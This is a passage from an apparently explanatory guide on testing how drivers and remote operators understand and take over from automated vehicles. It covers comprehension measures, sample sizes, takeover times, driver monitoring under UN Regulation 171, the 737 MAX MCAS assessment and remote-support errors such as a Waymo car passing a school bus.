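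Each participant should experience, at least twice, every mode and mode change that the car allows, so that the tester sees both the first encounter and the effect of practice. In the main test, the road ahead should give no clue about what to do. A participant who sees roadworks may grab the wheel because of them, and the tester then can't tell whether the message worked.

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
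|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | Stop the drive, blank the screens, and ask who is steering and whether the participant must watch the road | The wording of the question may suggest an answer |
| Errors | Count wrong buttons, missed changes of mode, and hands off the wheel when the car requires them | People can do the right thing out of habit |
| Gaze | Record where the participant looks | Looking at an icon is not the same as understanding it |
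| Reliance | Provide a tablet and note when the participant picks it up and puts it down | A cautious person may watch the road while knowing that they don't have to |
| Questionnaires | Ask for ratings after the drive | People can't report a misunderstanding they are unaware of |

These measures are most useful together. A participant who picks up the tablet at Level 2 may be careless or may believe that the car is monitoring the road, and their answer to the direct question shows which.

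Some wrong answers are also far more dangerous than others. A Level 3 user who thinks they must watch the road loses some convenience, while a Level 2 driver who thinks the car is watching may crash. A single "percentage correct" score treats both errors alike. An older method for testing warning icons, now part of an SAE standard, avoids this problem. Participants write what they think an icon means, and the tester sorts the answers into nine categories, including one for confusions that threaten safety. A maker could set a strict limit for that category and a looser one for other errors.

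### Why liking or trusting a display is not understanding it

A person in mode confusion doesn't feel confused. The officers of the Royal Majesty would probably have rated their misleading console map highly for clarity and trust, because it was easy to read and seemed to have only one meaning.

A tester can detect confident misunderstandings by asking participants what the car is doing and how sure they are. Participants who are wrong but unsure will probably check the display again, but those who are wrong and certain have no reason to, so the tester should count them separately. A satisfaction survey would not distinguish them from participants who are right and certain.

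Souman, Post and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs*. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and the Dutch transport ministry had asked them how to measure whether a car gives "clear and unambiguous" information. They wrote 24 statements, such as "The information is confusing", asked seven experts to rank them, and kept 15. Then 99 people looked at still pictures of six dashboards and rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

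Many of the statements produced nearly the same answers, so the team dropped six. A factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together, sorted the remaining nine statements into two groups. One group concerns perception, such as whether the information is legible, and the other concerns comprehension, such as whether it could have several meanings. Answers to the nine statements were highly consistent (0.93 out of a maximum of 1). This is evidence that the statements measure the same thing, but not that they measure whether people understand the information correctly.

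Next, 23 people watched one-minute videos of three changes of mode: from Level 3 to manual driving, from manual driving to Level 3, and from Level 2 to Level 3. Each change had a clear version and a deliberately bad one, with vague or missing explanations, inconsistent colours and sounds that did not match the display. Each participant saw one version of each change. They rated the clear versions higher on both perception and comprehension, so the questionnaire can be used to distinguish a better design from a worse one. But even the bad versions received positive comprehension ratings on average. Souman and colleagues concluded that a score alone can't be used to judge whether a display is good enough, and recommended comparing the score with that of an agreed benchmark display.

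After each change, they also asked participants whether they still needed to steer, brake and pay attention. The answers did not clearly distinguish the good displays from the bad. People did best after the change to manual driving, apparently because they assumed that a driver must always be ready to do all three. The team decided that the questions were a poor measure of understanding. The results could also mean that even the clear displays failed to teach people their new role and that the questionnaire did not detect this. A more specific question, such as "May you read a book now?", would help show which explanation is right, because habitual caution would influence the answer less.

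Free descriptions didn't work well either. Two raters scored what participants said they had seen in the car, and agreed about as often as expected by chance. They agreed better, but still not very well, on what participants thought the things they had seen meant. A tester who wants to use free descriptions should first have the raters practise on a few pilot interviews until they agree.

Another measure, which Souman and colleagues found in the literature, combines accuracy with speed. Participants indicate when they think they understand the display, then answer questions about it. The score is

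*A* × (1 − *t*/*t*max),

where *A* is the share of correct answers, *t* is the time the participant took and *t*max is the longest time allowed. Someone who says they don't understand scores zero. With a limit of ten seconds, a participant who gets 80 percent right after 4 seconds scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A participant who gets everything right after 5.2 seconds also scores 0.48. The first may have a dangerous false belief and the second has none, so a tester should report accuracy and time separately.

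For now, the nine-item questionnaire is best for choosing between two designs of the same function. Before anyone uses it to approve a car, researchers need to find out whether its scores predict what drivers know and do.

### How many participants are enough

The best-known rule for car studies concerns controllability, which means that drivers can keep the car safe when the system makes a mistake or reaches a limit. If 20 out of 20 ordinary drivers pass in a given scenario, the maker can take this as a basic indication that at least 85 percent of all drivers would. The rule is in the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), a 2009 document from ACEA, the European carmakers' association. RESPONSE 3, a project with European Commission funding, developed the code, and companies apply it voluntarily.

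The figure comes from running the earlier 59-user calculation in reverse. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the success rate *p* at which *n* people would all succeed exactly 5 percent of the time:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 20 this is 0.861, or about 86 percent.

This is a modest claim. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has one class for situations that at least 90 percent of drivers can control and another for at least 99 percent. Showing 90 percent takes 29 successes and no failures, and showing 99 percent takes 299. The table gives the chance that a design passes each test.

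| True success rate | 20 of 20 | 59 of 59 | 299 of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | Under 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 95% | 36% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

A design that works for 95 percent of people will fail the 20-of-20 test almost two times in three. A design that works for exactly 99 percent will almost certainly fail the test meant to prove that it does, so a maker needs a considerably better design to have a good chance of passing.

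A maker can allow for one failure by recruiting more people. With one failure, it takes 46 participants to support a claim of 90 percent, 93 for 95 percent and 473 for 99 percent. The maker has to choose this rule before the test. If one of 20 participants fails, the lower bound drops from 86 to about 78 percent, which tempts the maker to find something wrong with that participant's data. RESPONSE 3's rule counts only valid data sets, so the maker should also write down the criteria for excluding participants beforehand. Data from a participant who never noticed the message are valid and count as a failure.

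Repeating the test causes a similar problem. A design with a true success rate of 90 percent has a 12 percent chance of passing a test that requires 20 successes out of 20. If the maker runs the test five times, the chance of passing at least once rises to 48 percent. A safety case should therefore list every test of the design, including those it failed. Twenty people who each meet a message three times don't count as 60 participants, because someone who misunderstands it once will probably do so again.

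The ACEA code lets a maker get the final proof of controllability from a test with ordinary drivers, a panel of experts, or a direct recommendation by the team that developed the system. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, by Galaske, Farid and Bengler, notes that the code has no quantified requirements for expert reviews, and uses a driving simulator to study how experts judge. The developers' recommendation seems the weakest of the three, since they are the people least likely to misunderstand the system.

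### What medical-device tests are for

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends usability tests with even fewer people. According to Souman and colleagues, its 2016 guidance sets a general minimum of 15 participants for each group of users, and makers have to work out whether they need more. If nurses, patients and family members all use an infusion pump, the minimum is 45. The participants must represent the real users and carry out every critical task under the expected conditions, and the test should show that they can do so without serious errors.

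If all 15 people in a group succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is only about 82 percent. A small test can still find faults. If a fault affects a share *q* of users, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* participants is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 15 participants, that chance is 96 percent for a fault that affects 20 percent of users, 79 percent for one that affects 10 percent, and only 14 percent for one that affects 1 percent.

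Fifteen people per group are enough to find most of the common faults while designers can still fix them, especially if the tester asks everyone who makes an error what they were thinking. They are too few to show that errors are rare. Carmakers could usefully copy the FDA's rule of counting each group separately. A study with five people in each of four age bands has 20 participants, but if all five people over 55 succeed, the lower bound on the success rate for that age band is only 55 percent.

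### The people and conditions that studies leave out

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety star ratings, opposes tests with inexperienced users. Its technical director told Souman and colleagues that a design can be clear to people who know the brand and less clear to others. He is probably right, which is a reason to test both groups, since someone driving a rental car has the same duties as a driver who knows the brand. The TNO study mentions giving the groups different weights, but this could hide a serious problem. If 98 percent of experienced users and 60 percent of new users succeed, and experienced users count for 80 percent of the score, the combined score is about 90 percent. It would be safer to require each group to pass.

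Volunteers are also more alert than ordinary users because they know that something is going to happen. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) gave participants ten minutes of training and then six takeover requests in each 15-minute drive, or one every two and a half minutes. That is a sensible way to compare several signals, but it can't show how many people would notice the first request after an uneventful hour. Measuring that requires long drives with a single unannounced request. Each person provides only one usable result, so a 59-person study takes 59 long sessions, which is probably why such studies are rare.

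Short test sessions don't show what people forget or which habits they develop. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2022) extends the earlier code to Levels 3 and 4 with a list of 155 main questions for developers. Some concern what happens after release, such as whether drivers lose skills, misuse the system or change their behaviour over the years. A manufacturer could begin to answer these by inviting the same participants back after several months and repeating the comprehension questions without a refresher.

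Cao and colleagues also ask whether colour-blind drivers can tell the signals apart, whether people without a full range of hearing can hear the tones, and whether the sample for customer studies is representative. Developers may answer "no" to any question, though the code strongly recommends that they record why they left it unaddressed. They can therefore follow the code and still test with an unrepresentative sample.

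Random recruitment often misses small groups. If 5 percent of users have a certain disability, a random sample of 20 users has a 36 percent chance of including none of them. If the message fails for all of them but works for everyone else, the overall success rate is still 95 percent.

Hearing loss is more common than that in some groups of drivers. Chu and colleagues cite a study of 65,533 heavy-vehicle drivers in which 26.8 percent had hearing loss. Their experiment tested takeover requests that used a picture, seat vibrations or both, and people reacted fastest to the combination. None of the 40 participants, who were 18 to 44 years old and came from a university volunteer pool, reported hearing loss. Half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise.

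The two halves did not differ significantly, but Chu and colleagues warn that this does not prove they performed equally well. None of the requests used sound, so the earplugs removed nothing the participants needed. The experiment supports requests that combine pictures and vibration, but it can't show how a deaf driver would manage in a car that relies on a chime. People who have lived with hearing loss for years may also scan the road differently from people who have just put in earplugs. Some participants had trouble feeling the vibrations, so replacing sound with vibration alone would exclude other people. The remedy is to recruit a separate group of drivers with hearing loss, large enough to support the maker's claim, and test them with the signals the car will use.

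## Test whether a person can take over in time

A user may notice a takeover request, understand it and still act too late. The table of requirements allowed an illustrative nine seconds from the start of the request until the user is steering the car within its lane. To set a real limit, testers have to time people, and the times they measure depend on which moment they treat as the end of the takeover.

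### Time each part separately

The parts of a takeover overlap, and people don't always go through them in the same order. Someone may grab the wheel before looking up. Testers time every part from the moment of the takeover request.

| Part | The clock stops when | How to record it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The user breaks off what they were doing | Cabin video, or the last touch on a tablet | Whether they know what the signal means |
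| Looking up | Their gaze reaches the road | Eye tracker | What they take in |
| Hands and feet | A hand is on the wheel or a foot on a pedal | Touch and pedal sensors | Whether they have decided what to do |
| First deliberate input | The wheel turns by more than 2 degrees, or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 percent | Vehicle log | Whether it was the right input |
| Grasping the situation | They can describe what is ahead and what they must do | Stop the simulator and ask | How they would have driven on |
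| Stable control | The car has kept its lane and a safe distance for a set period | Vehicle log | How hard the user found it |

The thresholds in the fourth row come from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review that defines takeover time as ending at the first deliberate input. An international standards document defines it as ending at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers take to mean the moment a hand returns to the wheel or presses a button. Two teams could therefore report different takeover times for the same drive.

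### Why the first touch of the wheel proves little

Earlier experiments found that the time people need to get their hands on the wheel hardly changes from one situation to another. Liang and colleagues suggest that the movement is mostly reflex. A test that measures only this time will miss most of the effect of heavy traffic or a confusing junction.

Reaction time alone doesn't show whether a person can take over safely. Two users might both touch the wheel after two seconds, but one steers smoothly around roadworks while the other swerves towards a lorry in the next lane. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, calls even the first control input an incomplete measure of readiness, because looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to control the car develop at different speeds.

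Testers therefore also measure the quality of the driving that follows. A common measure is the shortest time to collision during the takeover. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, so a car 60 metres from a stopped lorry and closing at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. A longer minimum usually means a safer takeover, but a driver can also achieve one by braking violently, which is unpleasant and may cause a rear-end crash. Other measures include sideways acceleration, deviation from the lane, steering activity, heart rate and the user's own rating of the workload.

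Liang and colleagues counted 38 such indicators and found no agreed standard, so different teams can reach opposite conclusions about similar takeovers. A maker could also choose whichever indicator favours its design. Makers should define a successful takeover before the test, for example as one with no collision, no lane departure and no braking above a stated limit, and require each user to meet all the conditions. Averaging several indicators would let gentle steering offset a near miss.

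### What lengthens a takeover

Liang and colleagues found 277 records from 2010 to 2025 in two databases and kept 100 articles after removing duplicates and unsuitable studies. They compared these articles but did not run a new meta-analysis, because meta-analyses already existed. In one of these, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds.

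With a range that wide, the average is a poor guide to any particular car. The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, some related to the situation and others to the driver. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. The type of signal also affects takeover time. In a study by Yoon and colleagues (2019), people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request but 1.88 when the seat or wheel also vibrated.

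The evidence on age is mixed. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. Li and colleagues (2018), who interrupted people while they were reading, measured 3.61 seconds for younger drivers and 4.33 for older ones. A maker can't assume either result applies to its own car, so it needs to test older users separately.

These factors also occur together. A tired person reading in heavy traffic at night may be slower than any single-factor experiment would suggest. No study can try every combination, so testers have to pick bad ones that the design allows. For example, if the car lets people watch films on a busy motorway, the test should include both conditions at once.

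### How the time budget changes behaviour

People often respond more slowly when they have more time to take over. When Shahini and colleagues (2023) gave drivers 5, 8 and 10 seconds, the mean takeover times were 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds. Huang and Pitts (2022) found almost no change between time budgets of 4 and 7 seconds, but Zhang and colleagues saw the effect across their meta-analysis. Drivers with longer budgets also drove better after taking over. Under a tight budget, people respond quickly and tend to overreact.

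People may also take over slowly by choice. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, gave 37 people in a simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, with a countdown on the screen and no hazard ahead. Some waited until the countdown ran out. Their times show when they preferred to take over, which could be much later than the earliest moment they were able to.

Missed requests distort the results in the other direction. In a second simulator study by the same team, 29 people had seven seconds to take over before the car reached an obstacle, and they missed 18 of 232 requests, almost 8 percent. When they responded, they took 2.92 seconds on fast rural roads and 2.43 seconds in the city, a statistically significant difference. But they had missed more requests in the city, and when Gomaa and colleagues counted every miss as seven seconds, the difference was no longer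 significant.

Even a recorded time of seven seconds is too short for someone who never responded. A better report gives the share of all users who had taken over after one second, two seconds and so on, counting those who missed the request as not having taken over yet. The misses can also help identify the fault. The half of the participants who looked at the road less missed 14 requests, 12 of which had appeared only on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel.

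Researchers have recommended time budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments often use seven, although Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds, from the recommended budgets and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after the driver's first input.

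They propose that the car should predict how long this particular driver will need to take over at that moment, add a buffer and time the request accordingly. They hypothesize that results follow an upside-down U, first improving as the time budget grows and then slowly getting worse, but nobody has yet fitted this curve to data. The decline mostly reflects inefficiency and discomfort, though users may also dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, which would be dangerous.

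An adaptive time budget would help when the car can identify the limit well in advance, as with a motorway exit on its map. It can't give the user more time when a sensor fails. If the car has only 250 metres of usable lane markings left, it can slow down, but it is too late to find out that the user is drowsy. The prediction is more useful earlier in the trip, when the car can still prevent a drowsy user from reading.

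### Simulators and real cars

Takeovers in real cars look much faster. Favarò and colleagues (2019) reported 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, with mean takeover times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these cases, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang's meta-analysis.

The manufacturers' cases probably came mostly from test drivers whose job was to watch the road, while many of the experiments deliberately distracted their participants. The two figures therefore differ in the people and the task as well as the vehicle, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that simulators make people look slow or that real users need only a second. A fair comparison would give the same drivers the same book to read and the same request to take over, in both a simulator and a car.

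Testers can't ethically surprise a volunteer with a stopped lorry at 130 km/h, so road tests mostly cover harmless takeovers, and a person who sees no danger has little reason to hurry. A simulator can present dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Testers can run the harmless cases in both settings and check whether the distributions of takeover times match, including the slowest responses. If they match, the simulator's results for dangerous cases deserve more weight. Any mismatch measures the simulator's error in harmless cases, and testers can expect the error in dangerous cases to be at least as large.

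### Design for the slow users

In studies, takeover times are usually skewed, with many people clustered near the fast end and a long tail of slow ones. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. An invented group might have a median of 3 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. These values are close to those for the younger readers in Li's experiment, whose median would be about 3.2 seconds and log standard deviation 0.47 if their times were log-normal.

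The share of people who need longer than a budget *b* is

1 − Φ(ln(*b*/3)/0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For seven seconds, ln(7/3)/0.5 is 1.69, and 4.5 percent of people are too slow. For ten seconds it is 2.41, and the share is 0.8 percent. At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres every second, so the extra three seconds require it to recognise the limit 108 metres earlier.

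| | 7 s budget | 10 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at 130 km/h | 253 m | 361 m |
| Too slow | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Too slow if the median is 4 s | 13% | 3.3% |
| Too slow if the log standard deviation is 0.6 | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Less than 4 s left after the first input | 50% | 8.3% |

The mean of this group is 3.4 seconds. If a designer doubled it and allowed 6.8 seconds, 5 percent of people would still be too slow. The third and fourth rows show that the small percentages are sensitive to small changes in the distribution. If heavy traffic adds one second to the median, the share of people who take longer than ten seconds roughly quadruples. A slightly wider spread nearly triples it, and the spread is hard to estimate from a few dozen people.

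The last row uses the original median and spread, and includes time for the work that remains after the first input. Li and colleagues (2021), cited by Liang and colleagues, tried buffers of three to six seconds and found that drivers needed at least four to keep collisions below a preset rate. If that holds for the invented group, a seven-second budget gives only half of them enough time. To leave 99 percent of them four seconds, the car would have to send the request 13.6 seconds ahead, or 491 metres at 130 km/h.

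Slowing the car is often an easier way to give the user more time than detecting hazards from further away. At a steady 80 km/h, a car takes over 16 seconds to cover 361 metres. The designer also has to plan for users who still respond too slowly. If 0.8 percent of takeovers are late, a fleet that issues 100,000 requests a year will have 800 late takeovers. The car will therefore regularly use the safe stop that UN Regulation 185 requires when the user does not respond, and that stop needs as much testing as the request.

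### What driver monitoring can detect

If a car detects that the user isn't ready, it can issue a takeover request earlier or keep control. Most monitoring systems infer readiness from a camera aimed at the face and sensors in the steering wheel. In their text, Liang and colleagues describe gaze signals as ready for use, but in their table they class the evidence for them as "emerging" and warn that poor light or a covered face can prevent the camera from tracking gaze.

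Testers should first check whether the system correctly detects where the driver is looking and where their hands are. They can compare its gaze readings with those of a laboratory eye tracker, for people of different heights and faces, with and without glasses, by day and by night. They should also have drivers follow scripted patterns of glances. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 1.8 seconds and then forward for 0.2 has their eyes off the road 90 percent of the time, but never long enough at once to set off a five-second timer. The San Antonio driver did something similar. A system that adds up the time spent looking away over the last 20 seconds would detect this pattern.

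Testers should check separately whether correct readings of eyes and hands predict a good takeover. Average accuracy is a misleading score for this. If 95 percent of users are ready at any given moment, a monitor that always reports "ready" is right 95 percent of the time but never detects a user who isn't ready. Testers should instead count how often the monitor reported "ready" before a failed takeover.

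A person can also look at the road without paying attention to it, for example while thinking about an argument at work. To measure this, testers can ask participants to keep looking ahead while doing mental arithmetic, then either stop the drive and ask what was in front of the car or make a vehicle ahead brake. If participants' answers and reactions get worse but the monitor detects nothing, their attention has lapsed even though their eyes stayed on the road.

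When a car talks to its driver, the monitor's readings are harder to interpret. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may only have done what the car asked. The request also takes attention and time that the driver needs for the road. Feng recommends checking such exchanges against separate measures of comprehension and against how the person then drives. A monitor that works with one style of prompt needs retesting when the prompts change.

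### What UN Regulation 171 requires of drivers and cars

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, whose drivers must supervise throughout. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, brought it into force in September 2024. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze, and counts looking at the dashboard as looking away. The table gives the latest permitted time for each response if the driver keeps looking away while the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h.

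| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask for eyes on the road, normally with a visual signal plus sound or vibration | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more intensely | 289 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

When the driver's hands are off the wheel, the system must make its first request after five seconds, or after up to ten if the driver's eyes are on the road. It must follow with sound or vibration within another ten seconds.

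These limits differ from a time budget. A Level 2 driver may get no request before a danger, and a stopped car can be much closer than 181 metres. The regulation allows for limits that the system can't detect, provided the maker documents them and justifies to the authority why they don't make the system unsafe.

Under the regulation, a driver counts as looking at the road again after a glance of "sufficient duration", which must be at least 0.2 seconds. A glance of that length was enough to restart the Mach-E's timer in San Antonio. The regulation requires makers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, for instance by requiring a longer look back or warning the driver immediately. But it sets no threshold for how many glances are too many, so two makers could comply with very different monitors.

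UNECE also specifies tests of the vehicle's behaviour in more detail than tests of driver monitoring and warnings. The vehicle tests specify even the speed of a dummy pedestrian, 5 km/h, and require testers to keep driver input from affecting the outcome. For driver monitoring and warnings, the table of tests refers to the audit of the maker's safety documents and a general clause on physical tests. The authority still has to see each requirement work on a track or road, but the regulation doesn't prescribe any sequence of glances. Adding a few sequences, including the 1.8-second pattern above, would cost little and make it possible to compare cars.

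According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the first series of amendments lets cars start manoeuvres themselves and skip requests to hold the wheel. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany to get a hands-off system approved under the regulation. A second series, listed as adopted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), strengthens driver monitoring and extends the manoeuvres beyond motorways. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has summarised the new rules as hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. When drivers may let go of the wheel, the car can no longer use hand contact as a signal and depends on gaze.

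The introduction to Regulation 171 states that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road. WP.29 has also adopted Regulation 182, which requires systems that detect signs of fatigue (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026), and Regulation 183, which covers prolonged looks away from the driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). An alert driver who is looking at the road but thinking of something else would probably trigger neither system.

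### How attention changes over months

The introduction to Regulation 171 also warns that drivers may supervise less over time, and that a better system makes this more likely. To measure the decline, testers can record how much the same drivers look away from the road over months of using the system in their own cars. People also look away when they drive manually, some more than others, so testers should compare each driver's results with that driver's own manual driving. A rise that appears only with the system on is evidence of growing over-reliance.

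Drivers may also learn which small movements silence the warnings. The logs would then show fewer warnings, which would look like an improvement. Testers should compare warnings with the raw gaze data, and occasionally test how drivers respond to an unexpected request. They should repeat the measurements after a major software update, because drivers may keep habits that suited the old version.

Such data would help regulators now. In January 2026, the working party that prepares Regulation 171 discussed the regulation's second series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and asked whether anyone had evaluated them before adding to them. Norway raised a similar question and worried that the extensions would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The drafting group's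 chair replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety defects. That explains why the amendments keep coming, but it is not evidence of how drivers behave after a year of hands-off driving. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a response nobody tested realistically

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS activated when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, one of these sensors gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

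The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement, counter it at once with the controls and follow a known procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes setting two switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That class determined how strict the safety requirements for the equipment would be.

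Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control forces rise and watched the nose drop. But Boeing left out the failed sensor that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not experience the fault's other effects. In the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

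A different crew had faced the same fault on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight. They countered several movements before the captain used the switches to turn off the motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The next crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes without using the switches, and did not fully counter the last few. The captain of the Ethiopian flight began to correct the first movement about three seconds after it ended. His crew later used the switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The flight data suggest the crew reconnected the motor shortly before the final dive.

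These pilots would have done well on a test that timed only their first corrective input. But with several other alerts competing for their attention, they did not diagnose the fault and complete the procedure as Boeing had assumed they would. The NTSB noted that the responses differed across all three flights and never matched the assumptions. It did not conclude that the pilots were at fault, since its report dealt with the assessment process.

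US rules already required alerts to be understandable when several occur together. But AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) explains that the guidance for safety assessments let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond and gave no clear direction on multiple alerts. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019) sums them up as a call to evaluate how pilots will respond to multiple alerts.

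Congress then barred the FAA from issuing a new or amended certificate for a transport aeroplane unless the maker has used realistic assumptions about pilot response times, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US statutes. The ban applies from the day after the FAA issues related regulations. By 2021 the FAA was starting a review of research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts (FAA, 2021). The makers' association GAMA has since published guidance on predicting crew errors (December 2024) and on choosing representative pilots for certification tests (December 2025), both listed on its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page.

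The new law lets makers support their assumptions with "test data, analysis, or other technical validation methods", so a maker could rely on analysis and never test pilots with the full set of alerts. The FAA could prevent this by requiring simulator runs that begin with the failed part and reproduce everything the failure causes. Car regulators could require the same. One blocked camera may switch off lane keeping, disable the collision warning and trigger a takeover request within a second. A test that plays only the takeover request would repeat Boeing's mistake of testing one effect of a failure without the others.

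## Test remote supervision of many systems

The pilots of the 737 MAX could feel the control column shake, but a person who supports a driverless car from an office sees only what its cameras and data link deliver, slightly late. That person may have been dealing with a different car ten seconds earlier and serves many vehicles, so several requests can arrive at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. Testers therefore have to examine the queue of requests as well as the exchange between one operator and one vehicle.

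### Four kinds of remote support

In October 2026 the UK gave the UN drafting group a paper that sorts remote support into four categories, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The table adds what a tester should probably check first in each.

| Category | What happens | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | A remote person drives the vehicle | Delay and loss of the video link |
| Remote assistance | A remote person gives information while the automated system drives | Whether the answer is right and arrives in time |
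| Remote fleet management | A remote person observes the vehicles | Whether they notice the one that needs attention |
| Remote termination | A command disables automated driving until someone withdraws it | Whether it reaches every vehicle, and where each one stops |

How much a late answer matters depends on whether the remote operator is driving the car or assisting it. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes "immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance. If a car needs a quick answer to avoid a crash, its maker should test the operator as strictly as a driver, whatever the company calls the job. Tesla's remote assistants can also drive a vehicle at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

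The first UN rules left remote assistance for later, and their terminology is unsettled. According to UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal for the next version, the rules use "remote" 19 times but define only remote termination. The UK suggests agreeing on definitions first, then perhaps setting a performance requirement for vehicles that don't receive the remote support they expect.

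UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* deliberately gives no guidance on how to report that a feature needed remote interaction to get through a situation, so two companies could count such cases differently. The public currently has no counts to compare, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles need help.

### Give operators requests with known answers

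On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, records no crash and does not yet give a cause.

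Testers can look for such errors by replaying recorded requests whose correct answers they know. They can show one group of operators exactly what the vehicle sent, under normal time pressure, and give a second group the recordings from every camera and as much time as they want. If only the first group fails, the request left out something they needed or gave them too little time. If both fail, the question may be unclear. The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the answer "No" doesn't show which part the agent was denying.

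In other requests, the machine proposes an action and the operator only has to confirm it. Average accuracy is as misleading here as it is for a driver monitor, because an operator can score well by approving everything. The tester should plant wrong proposals and separately report the share that operators reject. The planted proposals have to be rare and spread over a full shift so that operators don't start to expect them. In a live control room, operators' answers to these proposals must not reach a real vehicle.

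Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept a machine's advice. An operator who approves everything late in the shift, or answers faster than anyone could have viewed the video, has probably stopped checking the advice. Their invented air traffic assistant frequently changes its recommendation, a fault that also applies to remote supervision. A tester can reproduce it by changing the vehicle's proposal while the operator is still reading the first version.

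Interruptions need a separate test because an operator who confuses two vehicles may send one an answer meant for the other. The tester lets an operator begin work on one vehicle, sends an urgent request from another, and then returns the operator to the first. The tester then asks where the first vehicle is and what it was waiting for.

All seven companies told Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions, but in Austin it did not reject a wrong answer. The tester should therefore send deliberately wrong answers in simulation or on a closed track and count how many the vehicle rejects. A maker could reasonably require a second opinion before the car acts on a "No", because the wrong "No" in Austin sent the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer.

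### Delay, a lost link and no answer

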